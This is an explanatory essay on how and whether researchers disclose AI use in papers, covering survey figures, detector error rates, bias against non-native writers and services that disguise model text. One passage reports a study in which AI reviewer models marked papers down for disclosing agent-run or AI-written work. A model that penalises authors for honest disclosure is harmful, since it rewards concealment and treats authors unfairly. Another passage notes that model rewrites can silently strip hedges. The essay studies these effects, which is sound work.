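Machine learning researchers use models heavily and probably feel little shame about it, but how conferences ask about that use may affect disclosure as much. ICLR encouraged authors to disclose it in a separate section, and EMNLP let them answer in a submission checklist. The American Association for Cancer Research requires disclosure, but *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that a detector found probable model text in 23% of the abstracts the association received in 2024, while fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI.

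### What the disclosures leave out

A disclosure can also be too vague to help a reader. In the medical education articles, statements averaged 43 words and typically used verbs like "enhance" and "improve" without saying what had changed. Among the ICLR statements, Mohapatra and Pruthi found a three-paragraph statement repeated word for word in 95 unrelated submissions. It says that the model only refined the language. That may be true of some of the 95 papers, but their authors evidently didn't write the statement to describe their own case.

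Authors seem more willing to disclose uncontroversial uses. Gray cites a small sample in which about 80% of disclosures mentioned proofreading and editing and about 3.5% mentioned generating text, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. In the *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers, people who had edited a paper with AI outnumbered those who had written a first draft with it by only 3.5 to 1. If both figures are roughly right, authors who use AI for drafting are much less likely to disclose it than those who use it for editing, although drafting matters more to readers.

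The most recent count comes from ICLR 2027, which requires a section on AI use. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read this section in 160 randomly chosen submissions, and all of them reported using AI. In 61, AI helped only with tasks such as polishing, translation and literature search. Another 37 also reported help with code, 37 reported help with ideas or analysis, and 24 reported that an AI had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own. The remaining paper used AI only as part of its method. Machine learning is an unusual field, but most of these submissions reported more than language help when disclosure was mandatory.

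### Why authors stay silent

Heaton reports an Oxford University Press survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about what to disclose. Matsubara, an obstetrician who has written about medical writing for years, shows why a careful author might be unsure. The JAMA journals ask for disclosure when AI helps to "edit" a manuscript but not when it checks grammar and spelling. When Matsubara informally tested both instructions on a model, the revisions were nearly identical. Matsubara, who typically revises a manuscript about 20 times, also notes that after many exchanges with a model, an author may no longer know which phrases are whose. That author could unknowingly sign a false disclosure statement.

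Documenting AI use also takes work that brings the author no benefit. Most researchers in the Oxford survey kept no records of their use, so they would have to reconstruct months of small requests from memory. Avi Staiman, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use and What Publishers Should Not Do* (2026), adds that some authors don't notice they are using AI at all, because software companies have built it into word processors and search tools. Others know that journals seldom check.

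Staiman says researchers leave AI use undisclosed mainly out of fear, because a single editor or reviewer who dislikes AI can be enough to sink a submission. Staiman runs a language-editing company and bases this on conversations in training courses, not a survey. The Oxford figures are consistent with it, though, as 44% of respondents worried that disclosure would harm how others see their work. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who declares that a model translated the paper also tells reviewers that English is probably not their first language, which may revive the bias that the translation removed. They suggest hiding statements about language help until review is over.

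Confusion and modesty can't explain all undisclosed use. Ans and colleagues cite the *Nature* survey, in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% hadn't done so but were willing to.

### Whether disclosure costs an author anything

Outside science, Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person or organisation disclosing it, according to *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). Akpinar and colleagues tested scientific abstracts on 69 readers who knew machine learning and found something different.

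The abstracts came from papers written before ChatGPT. Each had three versions: the authors' own, one that a small model had edited, and one that the model had written from the full paper. Half of the readers were told which version they were reading, and the others had to guess. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the edited abstracts averaged 0.28 among readers who had to guess and 0.83 among readers who were told. The authors' own versions scored 0.38 and 0.78. The fully generated abstracts scored about the same in both groups (0.51 and 0.54).

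This is encouraging for authors who polish with AI, but it doesn't settle the question. The undisclosed versions may have done badly because readers who have to guess whether AI wrote a text become suspicious of all texts. Journal readers who aren't guessing may start out more trusting. The researchers also made the disclosure themselves, so no author had to admit using AI.

Leysen and colleagues tested directly whether a paper's statement on AI use affects how AI reviewers rate it. They took 150 of the ICLR 2027 submissions and replaced only this statement, using up to nine versions that ranged from "no AI" through writing help to a paper written entirely by AI. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, rated the resulting papers from 0 to 10. Statements about help with writing, code or research changed the average rating by between −0.07 and +0.13 points, and none of these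 differences was statistically significant.

Disclosing heavier use did lower ratings. When the statement described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments and drafted the text under the authors' review, three of the six models lowered their ratings significantly, Argon by as much as 0.48 points. When the statement described the work as done entirely by AI, all six did so, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. The researchers also simulated a conference that accepts the best 27.4% of papers. If one author disclosed agent work and nobody else disclosed any AI use, the models that penalised the disclosure rejected more of the papers they would otherwise have accepted, 8 to 18 percentage points above the share that a second review alone would have rejected. An author facing such a reviewer would do better to describe the agent as an assistant, a perverse result for a policy meant to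 tell readers about this kind of work.

Leysen and colleagues know of no experiment on whether a disclosure alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The nearest evidence concerns the text itself. In a simulated peer review, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that reviewers' decisions didn't depend significantly on whether AI or a person had written the abstract. In real reviews, a study that Leysen and colleagues cite found that reviewers gave weak papers lower marks when a detector found model text in them, but didn't do the same to strong papers. If that holds, authors who don't disclose can still be marked down, because reviewers can react to the prose.

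Some journals now try to ease authors' fear of being penalized for disclosing AI use. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced in November that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal require every paper they publish to include an explicit statement naming the AI tools used and the tasks they were used for. They also said there should be no "penalty" for using AI. Outside reviewers may not share the editors' view.

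### Chatbot phrases left in a paper

The strongest evidence that a model helped with a particular paper is a sentence that only a chatbot would write. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reported in 2024 that an introduction in the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The authors, reviewers and editors had all missed it.

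Searching for such phrases works less well. The magazine's journalists looked for "as of my last knowledge update" in four databases and found it once in 2020 and 136 times in 2022. But papers that study chatbots also quote the phrase, and the search couldn't exclude them. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so either the year is wrong or most of the hits weren't text left over from ChatGPT. Gray estimates that there were a few dozen undeniable early cases, among several million papers a year. Authors who reread their paper will delete the phrase, so the search mostly finds papers by careless authors.

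Even a chatbot phrase left in a paper proves only that someone pasted in a chatbot's output. It doesn't show whether the model drafted the paragraph or reworded the authors' own. An invented reference is weaker evidence, since people made up or garbled references before chatbots existed.

### What a detector's verdict is worth

A detector is software that labels a single text as written by a person or by a model. It can miss a model's text or flag a person's. How far an editor can trust a flag depends on how often the detector makes each error and on how common the forbidden use is.

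Imagine a journal that allows polishing but forbids manuscripts that a model wrote outright. It receives 1,000 manuscripts. A model wrote 50 of them, polished 600 and had no part in 350. Suppose its detector has the error rates that Saha and colleagues measured for Pangram's on peer reviews, flagging 98.3% of generated texts, 3.1% of polished ones and no human ones. The flags would then be:

- generated manuscripts: 50 × 0.983, or about 49;
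- polished manuscripts: 600 × 0.031, or about 19;
- unaided manuscripts: none.

Of the 68 flagged authors, 49 (72%) broke the rule, and the other 19 only polished their text, which the journal allows. If authors who submit generated papers are rarer, say 10 in 1,000, the detector flags about 10 of them and the same 19 polishers, so about two thirds of the flagged authors have broken no rule, even though the detector's error rates are unchanged. Saha and colleagues tested reviews, and the error rates for papers may differ, but any detector that sometimes mistakes polishing for generation has this problem wherever polishing is common. A flag gives an editor a reason to question the author, but it is a poor basis for rejecting the paper.

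Estimates of AI use also depend on the cut-off for counting a paper. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) cites work that detected AI-generated text in nearly 90% of orthopaedic papers, where disclosure remains extremely low. Richard She's detector found at least one AI-generated passage in 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025. Orthopaedic surgeons are unlikely to use models seven times as much as other medical researchers, so most of the difference probably comes from the detectors and what they count.

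### Non-native writers and false accusations

Early detectors made more errors on some people's writing than on others'. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English exam for non-native speakers. On average the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and nearly every essay was flagged by at least one detector. The same tools were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren.

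Most of these detectors measured how predictable each word was to a language model. Models tend to choose predictable words, and so do people with a small vocabulary in a second language. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the share wrongly flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%, so using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged for it.

People make the same mistake. The readers in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment who had to guess were right 35 times out of 98, when chance would give about 33. One of them thought a human-written abstract was by a non-native speaker, then decided that a model had probably written it. Practice may help, since Gray cites a study in which people who often use ChatGPT for writing were accurate even when the text had been deliberately disguised. Editors vary in how much of this practice they have, and an author can't tell how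 experienced the paper's editor will be.

Staiman calls detection tools "notoriously unreliable". That was fair in 2023, but newer detectors are much better. Even allowing for the age of the human reviews in Saha and colleagues' test, the description doesn't fit a detector that flagged none of them. Staiman also objects that screening every submission suggests to authors that help with language is forbidden, when most publishers permit it. This objection holds up better. Second-language authors also remain the hardest case for a good detector, because many of them use a model to polish their writing. The detector can correctly attribute the wording to a model even when the findings and the argument are entirely the author's.

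### Text that a model has disguised

Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist, argues that authors can also make the usual signs of AI use much less visible by having a second model rewrite the first model's draft. Mıhcı founded HumanizeMy.ai, so he has an interest in people believing this. His analysis, which TechRadar covered in September 2026 in *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing*, counts AI-associated words in 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, these words became about seven times as common in computational linguistics and about five times as common in neuroscience, with no clear change in mathematics. "Delve" appeared in 2.75% of the abstracts in 2024 and 0.12% in an incomplete sample for 2026.

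Those counts show that word lists go out of date, but they don't test whether the disguise works. "Delve" could have vanished because authors deleted it or because newer models use it less. Staiman's company is better placed to judge demand for the service, and reports a surge in requests to "de-AI" texts that a model wrote or translated. The requests come from authors who fear that a detector or an observant editor will notice. Some of them equate AI use with plagiarism, so they try to hide it when the journal would have accepted a sentence of disclosure.

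Disguising the use of a model makes detection less reliable over time, and it may also harm the text. Experiments on editing found that a rewrite often changes how firmly a sentence asserts a finding, even when the model is asked only to paraphrase. If an author has one model polish a paragraph and a second roughen it to disguise the first model's work, either rewrite could remove a hedge such as "may", and the second does nothing to help the reader.

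Authors who are falsely accused also need evidence. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that a disclosure made at submission can protect authors if a detector wrongly flags their work. Dated drafts and saved conversations would protect them better, because they show the text as it was before the model changed it.

### What readers can no longer check

When authors don't disclose that they used a model, readers can't tell a translated paragraph from a generated one. Gray expects readers to draw their own conclusions, and thinks some may come to distrust everything until it is proved sound. That distrust would hurt careful users of a model as much as careless ones.

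Without a disclosure statement from the Recife team, a reader has no reason to ask for the Portuguese draft behind a doubtful sentence, or to wonder which explanations a model left out.

Undisclosed use also makes the problem harder to study, because comparisons like the one in the ophthalmology journal become less reliable. Matsubara thinks the main value of disclosure may be as a record that researchers could later use to work out how AI help relates to the quality of papers.

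### The view that only the content matters

Some researchers think undisclosed AI use doesn't matter if the paper is right. One reader of The Scholarly Kitchen, who reviews for journals, asked who cares whether a good and original submission used AI. Another pointed out that authors are responsible for every word and can't blame the software. Feng and colleagues place language models alongside the mentors, professional editors and translators that scientific writers have long relied on. Few papers declare all of that help.

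Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers shouldn't mark a paper down for the tools used, just as they shouldn't mark it down because a master's student collected the data instead of the professor. They suggest that conferences collect the disclosure statement and consider not showing it to AI reviewers. Authors would then have much less reason to hide their use of these tools, and readers would still get the information.

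The argument that disclosure matters little if the content is right is strong for polishing. An author who compares each edited sentence with the original has checked the content, and the reader loses little by not knowing that a model was used. The argument is weaker for a literature summary or an explanation of the results, because the reader often can't tell whether the content is right without going back to the sources. Papers that use many marker words also seem to be retracted more often, perhaps at almost twice the usual rate, according to work that Gray cites. Paper mills may account for much of that difference, so it doesn't show that models make honest papers worse, but it does make it risky to assume that a paper's content is right.

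The view also depends on somebody checking the content. The reviewer who asked why anyone should care about AI use also described reviewing a manuscript with two others. That reviewer rejected it, and another asked for major changes. The remaining reviewer accepted it outright, after pasting in a chatbot paragraph general enough to fit any paper.
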